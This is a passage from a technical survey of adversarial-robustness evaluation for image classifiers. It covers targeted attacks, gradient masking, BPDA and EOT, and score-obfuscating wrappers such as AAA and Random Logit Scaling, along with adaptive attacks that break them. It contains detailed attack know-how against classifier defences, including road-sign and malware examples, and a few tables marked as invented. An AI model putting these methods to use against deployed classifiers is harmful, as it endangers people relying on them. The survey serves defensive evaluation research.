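| CIFAR-10, TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
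| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

On CIFAR-10 the gain is 46 and 63 images in every 10,000. More random starts would probably not have closed the gap, since they had stopped helping ordinary PGD in a related test on CIFAR-10. On the digit network, however, new starting points helped more than new targets. Its logits are far from linear within the perturbation budget, so a search can get stuck even when it targets the right class.

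Therefore, neither way of searching is safe to use alone. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion about loss functions. Margin loss was the most reliable on average, but on some models it did worse than cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Switching between cross-entropy and a margin-type loss within one run lowered measured robust accuracy by a further 1.05 or 1.39 percentage points on average, depending on the second loss.

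Attacks that only try to lower the true class's score gain the most from aiming at a specific wrong class. Tariolle and Yger ran such attacks without a target for a few steps, then targeted the wrong class with the highest score. On the ImageNet network, this raised SimBA's success rate from 43% to 70% and that of Square Attack with cross-entropy loss from 81% to 94%. Square Attack with its usual margin loss gained nothing, because it already tracks the highest-scoring wrong class at every step. On two adversarially trained networks, picking a target made no significant difference to either attack. On the larger of these, most of the 50 test images were either misclassified within 100 steps or never misclassified. Only 9 or 10 took longer than 100 steps, and these are the cases where a target can help.

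### What this costs with 1,000 classes

Trying every wrong class takes nine targeted searches when there are ten classes, but 999 on ImageNet. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) measure computation in forward and backward passes through the network. The full AutoAttack takes 9,727 passes on an image that withstands all of its attacks. A targeted search of 100 steps takes 200 passes, so trying every wrong class on ImageNet would take 199,800, about twenty times as many as AutoAttack.

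AutoAttack therefore tries only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. The shortcut can miss, because the class with the highest logit is not always the easiest to reach. Melamed and colleagues rank the classes by an estimate of distance instead:

$$d_j = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\lVert \nabla z_y - \nabla z_j \rVert}$$

The numerator is how far class $j$'s logit is below that of the predicted class (here the true class), and the denominator is how fast that gap closes as the image changes. A class that trails by 6 but gains 5 per unit of change needs 1.2 units to catch up, so despite its lower logit it is a better target than a class that trails by 2 and gains 1 per unit, which needs 2. Using this ranking, Melamed and colleagues caused misclassifications on images where AutoAttack had failed. The new predicted class originally had the 18th-highest logit for one of these images and the 52nd-highest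 for another.

Such images were rare on the models tested. Across five robust ImageNet networks, the new ranking lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points (3 of 5,000 images) compared with AutoAttack. It mainly saved time, since it needed only about a fifth of AutoAttack's computation to break every image that AutoAttack broke.

A shortlist of nine seems good enough for networks like these. It could do worse if a repair changes the order of the logits, for instance by adding dummy classes that take up places on the list.

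### Adversarial logit pairing

In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained ImageNet networks with a penalty on the difference between the logits for an image and those for an adversarial version of it. They tested this defence only against targeted attacks, and reported 27.9% accuracy under white-box attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The previous best was 1.5%, and their own adversarial training without the penalty reached 3.9%.

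Every attack used to measure the 27.9% accuracy targeted either a random class or the model's least likely class, and none took more than ten steps. Engstrom and colleagues attacked a network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Its accompanying evaluation code used 20 steps, and raising this to 100 lowered the accuracy substantially. They then ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps. Attacks with random targets reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen label on 98.6% of images. Untargeted attacks reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

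An ordinary network also had roughly 0% accuracy at this budget. The attack needed more steps on the defended network, whose loss surface was bumpier, but adversarial examples still existed, which makes this a surviving weakness as defined here.

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result in private correspondence, but said the figures in their paper came from different models, which they had not released. The 0.6% is therefore not a retest of the network that scored 27.9%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) also note in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that Engstrom and colleagues had tested a network trained with logit pairing on clean images, while the original paper mainly recommended combining the penalty with adversarial training.

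Mosbach and colleagues took a second released network, fine-tuned for a smaller version of ImageNet, and attacked it with random targets throughout. Its accuracy was 31.8% after 10 steps, 10.0% after 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when they also allowed 100 random starts. For networks they trained themselves on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, the penalty raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 9.4% to 13.5%. For those trained only on adversarial images, it raised accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5%. They were unsure whether even these gains were real or came from a loss surface that is harder to search.

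Testing only with targeted attacks made the original claim narrower than it appeared, but most of the overestimate of robustness on the released networks came from using too few steps. With more steps, attacks with random targets cut accuracy to 0.6%, and untargeted attacks lowered it by only another half a point. Targets may have done more harm in training. Kannan and colleagues also trained on targeted adversarial examples, which train a network to resist one wrong class at a time, and in further experiments Mosbach and colleagues got better results by training on untargeted ones.

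### Near-duplicate classes and harmful ones

Kannan and colleagues used targeted attacks because many ImageNet classes are nearly the same, such as closely related dog breeds, and an untargeted attack can succeed just by making the model mistake one breed for another. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had recommended targeted attacks on ImageNet for this reason.

The recommendation makes sense for judging an attack, since making a model confuse two breeds of terrier shows little about the attack's strength. Engstrom and colleagues object that it doesn't apply to judging a defence. A random target also hides serious errors. If an attacker can make the model label a terrier as a truck, but the randomly chosen target is a teapot, the image counts as safe.

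It is better to decide which errors matter and run attacks that aim for each one. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) does this with a cost matrix, whose entry $C_{jk}$ is the harm done when an attacker makes the model classify an example of class $j$ as class $k$. The entry is high for passing off a malicious program as benign, low or zero for the reverse, and could be zero for confusing two breeds of terrier.

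A model can be much safer against one error than against errors in general. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, show this for a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of an image. If the correct answer has share $p_y$ of the copies and wrong class $j$ has share $p_j$, no ℓ2 perturbation smaller than

$$r_j = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_y) - \Phi^{-1}(p_j)\right]$$

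can turn the answer into $j$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and a malignant tumour gets the correct label on 80% of copies, another malignant type on 15% and "benign" on 1%. The guarantee against "benign" reaches to 0.79, but the guarantee against any error stops at 0.47, because it is only as good as the one against the closest wrong class.

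### Which classes an attacker can force

A single robustness score leaves out which wrong answers an attacker can get. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured this by targeting one class at a time, using every image that neither belonged to that class nor was already classified as it. Some target classes required much larger perturbations than others. A tester can arrange such results in a table by true class and target class, and compare the tables from before and after a repair.

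The figures below are invented. A road-sign classifier has four classes, with 100 correctly labelled images of each. Each cell shows how many images an attacker can get classified as the target class, before → after the repair. The last column counts each image once, so its totals are smaller than the row sums, because an attacker can move some images into more than one class.

| True sign | To "stop" | To "yield" | To "30" | To "80" | To any wrong sign |
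|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 60 → 15 | 20 → 5 | 5 → 20 | 70 → 30 |
| Yield | 50 → 10 | – | 25 → 5 | 5 → 15 | 65 → 25 |
| 30 | 15 → 5 | 20 → 5 | – | 10 → 30 | 40 → 35 |
| 80 | 10 → 5 | 15 → 5 | 45 → 15 | – | 55 → 20 |

The repair cuts the number of breakable images, the usual measure of success, from 230 to 110 out of 400, and the number falls for every kind of sign. But the number of other signs that an attacker can make the model classify as "80" rises from 20 to 65, and these are probably the most dangerous errors in the table.

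Weighting the errors reverses the result, so that the repaired model does worse than the original. If reading another sign as "80" carries a penalty of 10 and every other error a penalty of 1, then adding up the penalties across the cells and dividing by the 400 images gives an average of 1.15 before the repair and 1.80 after it. Zhang and Evans do a similar calculation with guaranteed bounds in place of attacks.

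Counting newly vulnerable images could miss the change. Before the repair, an attacker may already have been able to cause a misclassification on all 65 images, but only as other classes. The negative flip rate, which counts images that withstood attack before and no longer do, would then be zero, even though in at least 45 cases an attacker can now turn a sign into "80" and previously could not. Whether a weakness counts as new therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as the budget.

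Making a classifier more cautious about a single class can produce such a shift. *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers* (2019) notes that as the penalty for missing a sensitive class grows without limit, the classifier ends up always predicting that class. Well before that point, an attacker should need a smaller change to the input to trigger that prediction. Raising the penalty for missing stop signs may therefore make it easier for an attacker to stop a car on a motorway.

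Targeted attacks can also expose failures in a repair that works on ready-made images from untargeted attacks. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a method that corrects an adversarial image by attacking it again, without a target, so that it crosses the boundary back into its original class. This works best when the wrong class borders the right one. A targeted attack can push an image into a more distant class, and the second attack may then end in a class in between. The method failed on some images that attackers had aimed at low-ranking classes.

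## Added layers that hide gradients

A layer added to a trained classifier can stop PGD by making the gradient unusable, without eliminating any adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference whose developers claimed white-box robustness. They found that seven relied on unusable gradients, and broke six of these completely and one partly.

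### How a layer spoils the gradient

Some layers, such as those that round pixel values, have no useful derivative. A layer that rounds to the nearest multiple of 16 turns any value from 105 to 119 into 112, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. JPEG compression causes the same problem.

Other layers apply random changes, such as adding fresh noise or resizing the image, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. If an attack uses only one sample per step, this randomness largely determines the direction of each step.

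A third group cleans the image in a loop before classification, often by running an optimisation for many steps. Computing gradients through the loop is like computing them through a very deep network, since the chain rule multiplies in one factor per step. Over fifty steps, a gradient scaled by 0.8 at each step shrinks by a factor of about 70,000, and one scaled by 1.2 grows by a factor of about 9,000.

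### Substituting a smooth function in the backward pass

A network computes its answer in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass, which goes through the same layers in reverse. Athalye and colleagues' answer to a layer with no useful derivative is backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It keeps the real layer in the forward pass and puts a smooth substitute in the backward pass. Many preprocessors $g$ barely change the image, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

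$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\Big|_{z=g(x)}$$

At each step, the attacker runs the current image through the real preprocessor and the classifier, then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the preprocessed image. The attacker uses that gradient to update the current image as if the preprocessor did not exist, then projects the result back into the perturbation budget.

With the rounding layer above, a pixel value of 117 reaches the classifier as 112. Suppose the classifier's gradient at 112 points towards a higher value. The attacker raises the pixel in steps of 2, to 119 and then 121, and at 121 the layer's output jumps to 128. That is 11 above the original value, which exceeds the attacker's budget of 8. Without the layer, the classifier would never have received a value above 125, so rounding can create a new weakness as well as hide an old one.

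BPDA works for any layer that has a differentiable approximation. Athalye and colleagues found that the approximation must be used only in the backward pass, because attacks that also used it in the forward pass failed completely or were many times less effective. BPDA also tends to need more steps than ordinary PGD, since each gradient is slightly wrong.

For cleaning loops, Athalye and colleagues suggest a change of variable. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is differentiable and produces only images that the loop $g$ leaves unchanged, so $g(h(z)) = h(z)$. The attacker can then search over $z$ using the gradient of $f(h(z))$, without differentiating through the loop.

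Croce and colleagues used another approach to attack a defence that runs five cleaning steps at each of eleven strengths. They averaged the classifier's gradients over the intermediate images, which pushes all of those images towards a wrong answer. Robust accuracy fell to 3.7%, compared with the 51.02% reported in the defence's original paper.

### Averaging gradients over the randomness

The standard attack on a random layer is expectation over transformation, or EOT. The attacker tries to fool the classifier on average over the random transformations $t$, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

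$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_x f(t_k(x))$$

At each step, the attacker draws $K$ random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and the classifier, and averages the gradients before changing the image.

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel is 0.2, and the layer adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 to that gradient. A single sample has the wrong sign 42% of the time, so PGD moves the pixel almost at random. The average of 25 samples has the wrong sign 16% of the time, and the average of 100 samples about 2% of the time. Each sample needs its own backward pass, so averaging 100 samples takes 100 backward passes per step.

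Croce and colleagues applied this to a purifier that adds noise to ten copies of an image, cleans each copy with a generative model, and averages the classifier's predictions. The purifier's designers had measured 69.71% robust accuracy using averaging with BPDA, which approximates the backward pass. But the purifier can be differentiated directly. Using the true gradient and 200 samples at each of ten steps, the new attack reduced robust accuracy to 33.7%. The classifier alone had 0%, so about half of the reported gain remained.

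### A front end with working gradients that mislead

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small convolutional denoiser in front of a trained classifier. This repair contains no rounding, randomness or long loop. The denoiser has a skip connection, which carries the input image around its layers so that they only have to compute a correction. Designers normally add skip connections to make gradients flow better.

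Boytsov and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser in front of it, using adversarial examples made with PGD. They used a learning rate of only about one millionth and trained for at most one pass through the data, whereas proper adversarial training on CIFAR takes dozens of passes. The trained denoiser returned almost exactly the image it received, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

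They also built randomised ensembles of three such models, which use a new random set of models for each prediction or gradient. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Boytsov and colleagues did not run BPDA where plain PGD had already succeeded.

| Model | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | PGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
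| One classifier with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end stops PGD but not Square Attack. The random ensemble stops Square Attack, because its scores change from one query to the next, but it does not stop PGD. Together they stop both, so a tester who runs only a gradient attack like PGD and a score-based attack like Square Attack will conclude that the model is robust, even though BPDA can break it almost every time.

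The false appearance of robustness was even stronger with adversarially trained classifiers. Boytsov and colleagues tested three ensembles with front ends, trained with different perturbation budgets. They ran AutoAttack with averaged gradients, followed by Square Attack. They then ran a simple adaptive attack, which creates adversarial images using the classifiers without their front ends, then tests them on the complete system.

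| Budget in training | Clean | AutoAttack | Adaptive transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 89.0% | 35.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 80.2% | 45.2% |

The best CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time had 71.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, so the 90.8% would have been a record by almost 20 points. AutoAttack also ranks the weakest of the three ensembles as the most robust.

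A control experiment suggests that randomness alone was not the cause. Boytsov and colleagues built random ensembles from three different kinds of network, without front ends. The weakest ensemble kept 64% accuracy under plain PGD but 29% under AutoAttack with averaged gradients, about the same as its members' average under PGD.

#### Why a differentiable layer can mislead an attack

A differentiable function has a slope at every point, but the slope may hold only over a tiny distance. If the front end computes $f(x) = x + r(x)$, the correction $r$ can be very small and still change very quickly. Take a single pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and an invented correction:

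$$f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(5000x) \qquad\qquad f'(x) = 1 + 5\cos(5000x)$$

The correction never exceeds 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual 0–255 scale, so the classifier receives almost the same image. But the slope swings between −4 and 6, and it is negative at 44% of points. PGD uses only the sign of the slope, so at those points it would push the pixel the wrong way. BPDA ignores the correction when computing the gradient, so it gets the direction right.

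It is unclear whether the trained front ends work this way. Boytsov and colleagues traced the gradients during an attack and found no infinite or undefined values. Only 10–30% of the gradient values were close to zero, both with and without the front end. With the front end, the gradients had more extreme values, by a factor of 10 to 100. This is consistent with a correction that changes quickly but does not prove it. The training method may also have contributed to the effect, since a front end can reduce its loss on PGD examples by making PGD fail.

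Boytsov and colleagues demonstrated weaknesses that survived the repair. They used the original classifiers to make the adversarial images for their transfer attack, and most of those images also fooled the repaired model. The front end might have added a few new failures near the decision boundary, but they did not look for images that fooled only the repaired model.

### The anti-adversary layer

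An attack usually lowers the model's confidence in its answer. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a layer that does the reverse. It first asks the classifier for its predicted label $\hat{y}$, then changes the image to make the classifier more confident in that label:

$$\gamma^{k+1} = \gamma^{k} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{\gamma^k} L(f(x+\gamma^{k}),\hat{y})\right)$$

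The change $\gamma$ starts at zero, and the classifier's final prediction is for the image $x+\gamma$. The layer needs no training. In the main experiments it took two steps of 0.15, so it could change a pixel value by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the attacker's limit of 8/255.

Adding the layer raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 60.53% to 79.21% on the most robust of five CIFAR-10 networks. But if an attacker has already made the classifier label a cat as "dog", the layer makes it more confident in that wrong label. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that any image that fools the original classifier also fools the repaired one. The images that AutoAttack found on the original network should therefore reduce the repaired network's accuracy to about 60.5%.

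They defend the layer by arguing that attackers rarely have full access. Many commercial services return only outputs, and the layer seemed to help in that setting. With the layer added, accuracy under Square Attack rose from 66.2% to 80.7% on the same network. On an ordinary network, accuracy under a score-based attack with 10,000 queries rose from 4.8% to 72.7%.

Croce and colleagues tested this argument with RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels. With 10,000 queries per image, it reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the layer. Alfarra and colleagues had measured 86.0% for both versions under label-only attacks, but Croce and colleagues suspect that Alfarra's team used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too early. The layer therefore protects against attackers who rely on scores, but an attacker without access to the weights can get around it by using only predicted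 labels.

This is the clearest case of a surviving weakness, since the layer is meant to leave every predicted label unchanged. Labels do occasionally change, but Croce and colleagues attribute this to numerical inaccuracy and report that it disappears with smaller steps. On one CIFAR-100 network, the layer lowered clean accuracy from 59.37% to 58.42%, so the network newly misclassified at least 95 in every 10,000 clean images.

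### Layers that made a network weaker

Transfer attacks from the original network are good at finding surviving weaknesses, but they can miss new ones. AID-purifier, the worst of the test-time defences that lowered robustness, is an example. It uses a second network, trained to recognise attacked images, and alters each input until that network classifies it as clean. Croce and colleagues compared adversarial images made on the original network with images made by using BPDA to attack the network and purifier together.

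| Dataset | Original network | With purifier, images from original network | With purifier, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.3% | 32.3% | 18.2% |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 10.5% | 62.0% | 29.1% |

On both CIFAR datasets, the purifier raised accuracy under the transfer attack but lowered it by more than five points under the direct attack, so it probably created new weaknesses there. On SVHN it helped even under direct attack, but the original network was unusually weak, and ordinary adversarial training gives more than 40%.

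Transfer attacks can also overstate a defence's robustness when they include unperturbed images. Croce and colleagues examined a defence that adds a layer based on a differential equation to a robust network. On images that AutoAttack had produced against the original network, the defended network's accuracy was 60.9%, compared with 53.9% for the original. But AutoAttack returns the unchanged image whenever its attack fails, so most of these images had not been perturbed. When Croce and colleagues transferred the strongest perturbations found, including those that had not fooled the original network, accuracy fell to 52.2%. Some perturbations that the original network withstood therefore seem to have fooled the defended one.

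#### MeanSparse

The MeanSparse operator replaces a feature value $a$ with the feature's mean $\mu$ whenever the two are close:

$$m(a) = \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le k\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the feature's standard deviation and $k$ sets the width of the blocked range. The derivative is zero inside that range, so the operator can mask gradients as well as block small perturbations. The developers reported that part of the robustness gain remained under their own adaptive attack.

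A MeanSparse model ranked first in Bunzel's comparison, with 75.28% robust accuracy. RobustBench now lists a lower figure for it, from a gradient attack with BPDA, and ranks it below the same network without MeanSparse. The same is true of RobustBench's other MeanSparse entry for CIFAR-10 and its one entry for CIFAR-100.

| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, BPDA |
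|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The leaderboard does not name the testers, so these results may not be independent of MeanSparse's developers. They still show that the whole measured gain depended on the choice of attack.

The evidence also suggests, less firmly, that the operator creates some new weaknesses. Robust accuracy ended 0.41 to 2.13 points below that of the original networks, and lower clean accuracy explains less than 0.1 of a point in each case. The operator could cause such failures in the same way as the rounding layer. When an attacker pushes a feature just outside the blocked range, the feature's value jumps from the mean to the edge of the range, which is a larger change than the attacker made.

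BPDA may instead have found old weaknesses that AutoAttack had missed on the original networks. On the CIFAR-100 network, the attack by Melamed and colleagues lowered AutoAttack's figure by only 0.01 points, which suggests that few such weaknesses remained. Running the new adversarial images through the original networks would help settle this, since any image that fools both versions shows an old weakness.

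### Warning signs and their limits

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a defence is masking gradients, and warn that the list may not cover every case. The table pairs each sign with a way a masked model can fail to show it.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | How masking can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | More steps should help, unless the search gets stuck | Both attacks may fail equally |
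| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker has all the same information and more | Randomness may stop the black-box attack too |
| An attack with no limit on distortion doesn't reach 100% | The attacker could replace the whole image | An attack may succeed at huge budgets but miss most adversarial images at 8/255 |
| Random sampling finds adversarial images that gradient attacks miss | A search with a useful gradient should do better than guessing | Adversarial images may be too rare for even 100,000 random samples to find |
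| A larger budget barely increases success | More allowed changes should mean more adversarial images | Success may rise steadily from a starting point that is far too low |

The front end studied by Boytsov and colleagues shows several of these signs. Its models kept some accuracy even at an ℓ∞ budget of 1, which lets the attacker turn any image into any other. The single model with the weakest adversarial training also kept 92.4% accuracy after all the gradient attacks, but Square Attack cut this to 41.0%. In the random ensemble of such models, this sign almost disappeared, as Square Attack lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%.

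Mild masking is harder to notice. On the three MeanSparse networks, AutoAttack overestimated robust accuracy by 2.2 to 3.1 points, even though it includes Square Attack. Masking this mild could easily pass all five checks, yet the overestimate was larger than MeanSparse's apparent improvement.

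## Wrappers that alter the scores a model reports

A score wrapper uses a classifier's finished logits to change the probabilities that the service returns, without changing the predicted label. An owner can add one to any trained network without changing the weights. The same adversarial examples still fool the classifier, so a wrapper can only hide the small score changes that guide a score-based search.

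### Adversarial Attack on Attackers

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed a wrapper, AAA for short, that makes progress look like failure. Let $l$ be the gap between the two highest logits. AAA divides the possible gaps into bands of width $\tau$ and reverses the trend inside each band:

$$l' = c - \alpha\,(l - c) \qquad\text{with}\qquad c = \left(\lfloor l/\tau \rfloor + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\tau$$

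Here $c$ is the middle of the band and $l'$ is the gap to report. With the default settings, $\tau = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$, a gap $l$ between 0 and 6 becomes $6 - l$.

For example, a classifier with two classes, cat and dog, might give a cat photograph a gap of 4.0, or 98.2% confidence in "cat". An attacker tries a change that lowers the gap to 3.5, or 97.1%. AAA reports a gap of 2.0 before the change and 2.5 after it, so the attacker sees the confidence rise from 88.1% to 92.4% and discards a useful change. A change that really raised the gap to 4.5 would look like progress to the attacker.

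AAA also tries to keep the reported confidence accurate. For each query it adjusts the logits $z$ over 100 small steps to minimise

$$\left|\,\mathrm{gap}(z) - l'\,\right| + \beta\,\left|\,\mathrm{conf}(z) - p^{*}\right|$$

where $\mathrm{conf}(z)$ is the highest probability and $p^{*}$ is a corrected confidence, obtained by dividing the original logits by a constant fitted on separate images. The default weight $\beta$ is 5.

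On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 2,500 queries per image, Square Attack reduced an undefended network to 0.09% accuracy and the same network with AAA to 80.59%. An adversarially trained network kept 67.44%, and its accuracy on ordinary images was almost 8 points lower.

Reversing the trend everywhere has an obvious flaw, since an attacker can search for higher scores instead of lower ones. Chen and colleagues tried this, and accuracy after 100 queries fell from 81.36% to 57.31%. They therefore added a second version, AAA-sine, with $\alpha = 0.7$:

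$$l' = l - \alpha\tau \sin\left(\frac{2\pi (l-c)}{\tau}\right)$$

The reported gap now rises with the true gap in some parts of each band and falls as the true gap rises in others. Attacks that searched only upwards, or in both directions at every step, lowered accuracy by less than two points, but this test also stopped at 100 queries.

### The Pendulum attack

The Pendulum attack, which Dashtbani and colleagues designed against AAA-sine, starts as an ordinary search for a lower margin. After ten failed attempts in a row, it accepts only changes that raise the margin. After ten more failures, it goes back to searching for a lower margin, and it continues to alternate in this way.

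They built this rule into Square Attack and ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. Ordinary Square Attack succeeded on 45.80% of images and the Pendulum version on 81.42%. Successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries with the Pendulum version, compared with 115 for the ordinary attack. One likely reason is that the reported gap can rise when the search moves towards the decision boundary or away from it, so the search often moves in the wrong direction.

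*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) reports nearly the same attack and explains why it works. Any stretch of the curve that only rises or only falls can mislead a search in one direction, but not in both. On an ImageNet network, reversing the search direction when the attack got stuck cut accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5% with AAA-sine and from 79.9% to 17.5% with the linear version, so the version that looked stronger under the ordinary attack was much weaker under this one.

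Four teams have tried adapted searches on AAA-sine, each with a different query limit. The last column shows how many more images the best adapted search broke than ordinary Square Attack did.

| Query limit | Tested by | Network and dataset | Extra images broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Chen and colleagues | WideResNet-28, CIFAR-10 | 1.9 points |
| 1,000 | Javeri and colleagues | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 13.8 points |
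| 2,500 | Fu and colleagues | RegNet-Y, ImageNet | 20.2 points |
| 10,000 | Dashtbani and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 35.6 points |

The trend is only rough, because the networks differ and the first row used different search rules and a smaller perturbation budget. Still, an attack that typically needs thousands of queries had little chance of succeeding in a test limited to 100.

Fu and colleagues propose their own wrapper, in which the reported gap jumps many times per band between a rising line and a falling one. With it, the RegNet-Y network kept at least 66.3% accuracy under all four searches they tried. The most effective was a simulated-annealing search, which sometimes accepts a worse image. But that search left the network with 61.5% accuracy even without the wrapper, compared with 3.1% under ordinary Square Attack, so surviving it is weak evidence that the wrapper works.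 An attacker who knows the settings can also calculate the true gap from the reported one, because the rising and falling lines produce separate ranges of values within each band.

### Random Logit Scaling

Random Logit Scaling draws a new factor $m$ for each query, from a range such as 0.5 to 10, and multiplies all the logits by it. The ratio between any two class probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^{m}$$

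so a factor above 1 pushes the classes further apart and a factor below 1 brings them closer together.

Suppose the cat photograph has a true gap of 2.0, or 88% for "cat", and the first query draws a factor of 0.6, so the attacker records a gap of 1.2. A useful change then lowers the true gap to 1.8, but the attacker will accept it only if the reported gap is below 1.2, which requires a factor below 0.67. The chance of that is under 2%, or about one in 6,000 if the range runs from 0.5 to 1,000, so a single low draw can stall the search.

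The measurements are consistent with this explanation. With the wide range, Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18 fell from 100% to 43.05%, and successful attacks took only 92 queries on average. In a separate test of query limits, the success rate was 44.5% at both 1,000 and 5,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues take this plateau as a sign of real robustness, but a frozen search would also produce it.

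Averaging over repeated queries, the black-box counterpart of averaging gradients over random transformations, lets the search progress again. With factors from 0.5 to 10, the noise in one reported gap is about half its average. Averaging 25 queries cuts this to about 10%, and averaging 100 cuts it to about 5%. The table shows Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-18. The tests with up to 10 queries per step used 2,000 images and at most 1,000 steps; those with 25 or more used 1,000 images.

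| Queries averaged per step | Factor 0.5 to 10 | Factor 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.48% | 36.34% |
| 5 | 50.50% | 41.22% |
| 10 | 55.48% | 42.53% |
| 25 | 62.45% | 75.73% |
| 50 | 72.20% | 70.13% |
| 100 | 74.07% | 73.24% |

At 25 queries per step, the attack broke three quarters of the images, averaging 889 queries per success. A tester who stopped at ten queries per step would wrongly conclude that the wide range resists averaging. Fu and colleagues rejected a randomised version of their own wrapper because an attacker can send the same image repeatedly until both possible answers appear.

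Averaging may not even be necessary. The wrapper multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of a ratio such as

$$\frac{z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}}}{z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{fox}}}$$

For logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, this ratio is 0.53, and it stays at 0.53 when the wrapper triples the logits. It reaches zero where "dog" overtakes "cat", so an attacker could track it instead of the margin, with one query per step. If the service returns probabilities, their logarithms give the same differences, unless the service rounds small probabilities to zero. Dashtbani and colleagues assume the attacker sees the scaled logits, but the only adapted attack they tried on their wrapper was averaging.

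### Gradient Confusion Defense

Javeri and colleagues use neither randomness nor a fixed curve. Their Gradient Confusion Defense chooses the reported probabilities $\tilde p$ separately for each image, so that the direction an attacker infers from them points away from the true one:

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \left\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \right\rangle \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i |p_i - \tilde p_i| \le 0.5$$

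Here $f$ is the difference between the two highest true probabilities, and $\tilde f$ is the difference between the two highest reported probabilities. A negative product would mean that steps that seem to help the attack actually hinder it.

The wrapper cannot solve this exactly, because the answer depends on gradients that depend on the answer. It approximates the gradients from the network's derivatives and runs a numerical optimiser for each query. Then it rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 and restores the original top class if the optimiser has displaced it. The procedure adds about 15% to the time per image.

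With two classes, the approximate problem has a simple solution. If $p$ is the true probability of "cat" and $\tilde p$ the reported one, the product is proportional to $p(1-p)\,\tilde p(1-\tilde p)$, which is never negative. The wrapper cannot reverse the attacker's direction, so the best it can do is push $\tilde p$ as close to 1 as the limit of 25 percentage points allows. It reports 100% for any cat photograph that the classifier rates at 75% or more, so an attacker who lowers the true figure from 90% to 85% sees no change. Below 75%, the reported figure falls with the true one. For example, 70% becomes 95% and 68% becomes 93%.

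With more classes, the wrapper can also tilt the direction by moving probability between them. On ten CIFAR-10 images, over 100 steps of Square Attack, the direction implied by the reported scores was off from the true one by 25 to 28 degrees on average, compared with 8 to 10 degrees for AAA. The angle would have to exceed 90 degrees to turn the attacker around. By Javeri and colleagues' theorem, an error of 27 degrees should make about 15% of comparisons between an image and a slightly changed copy wrong, which would slow a search but hardly stop it.

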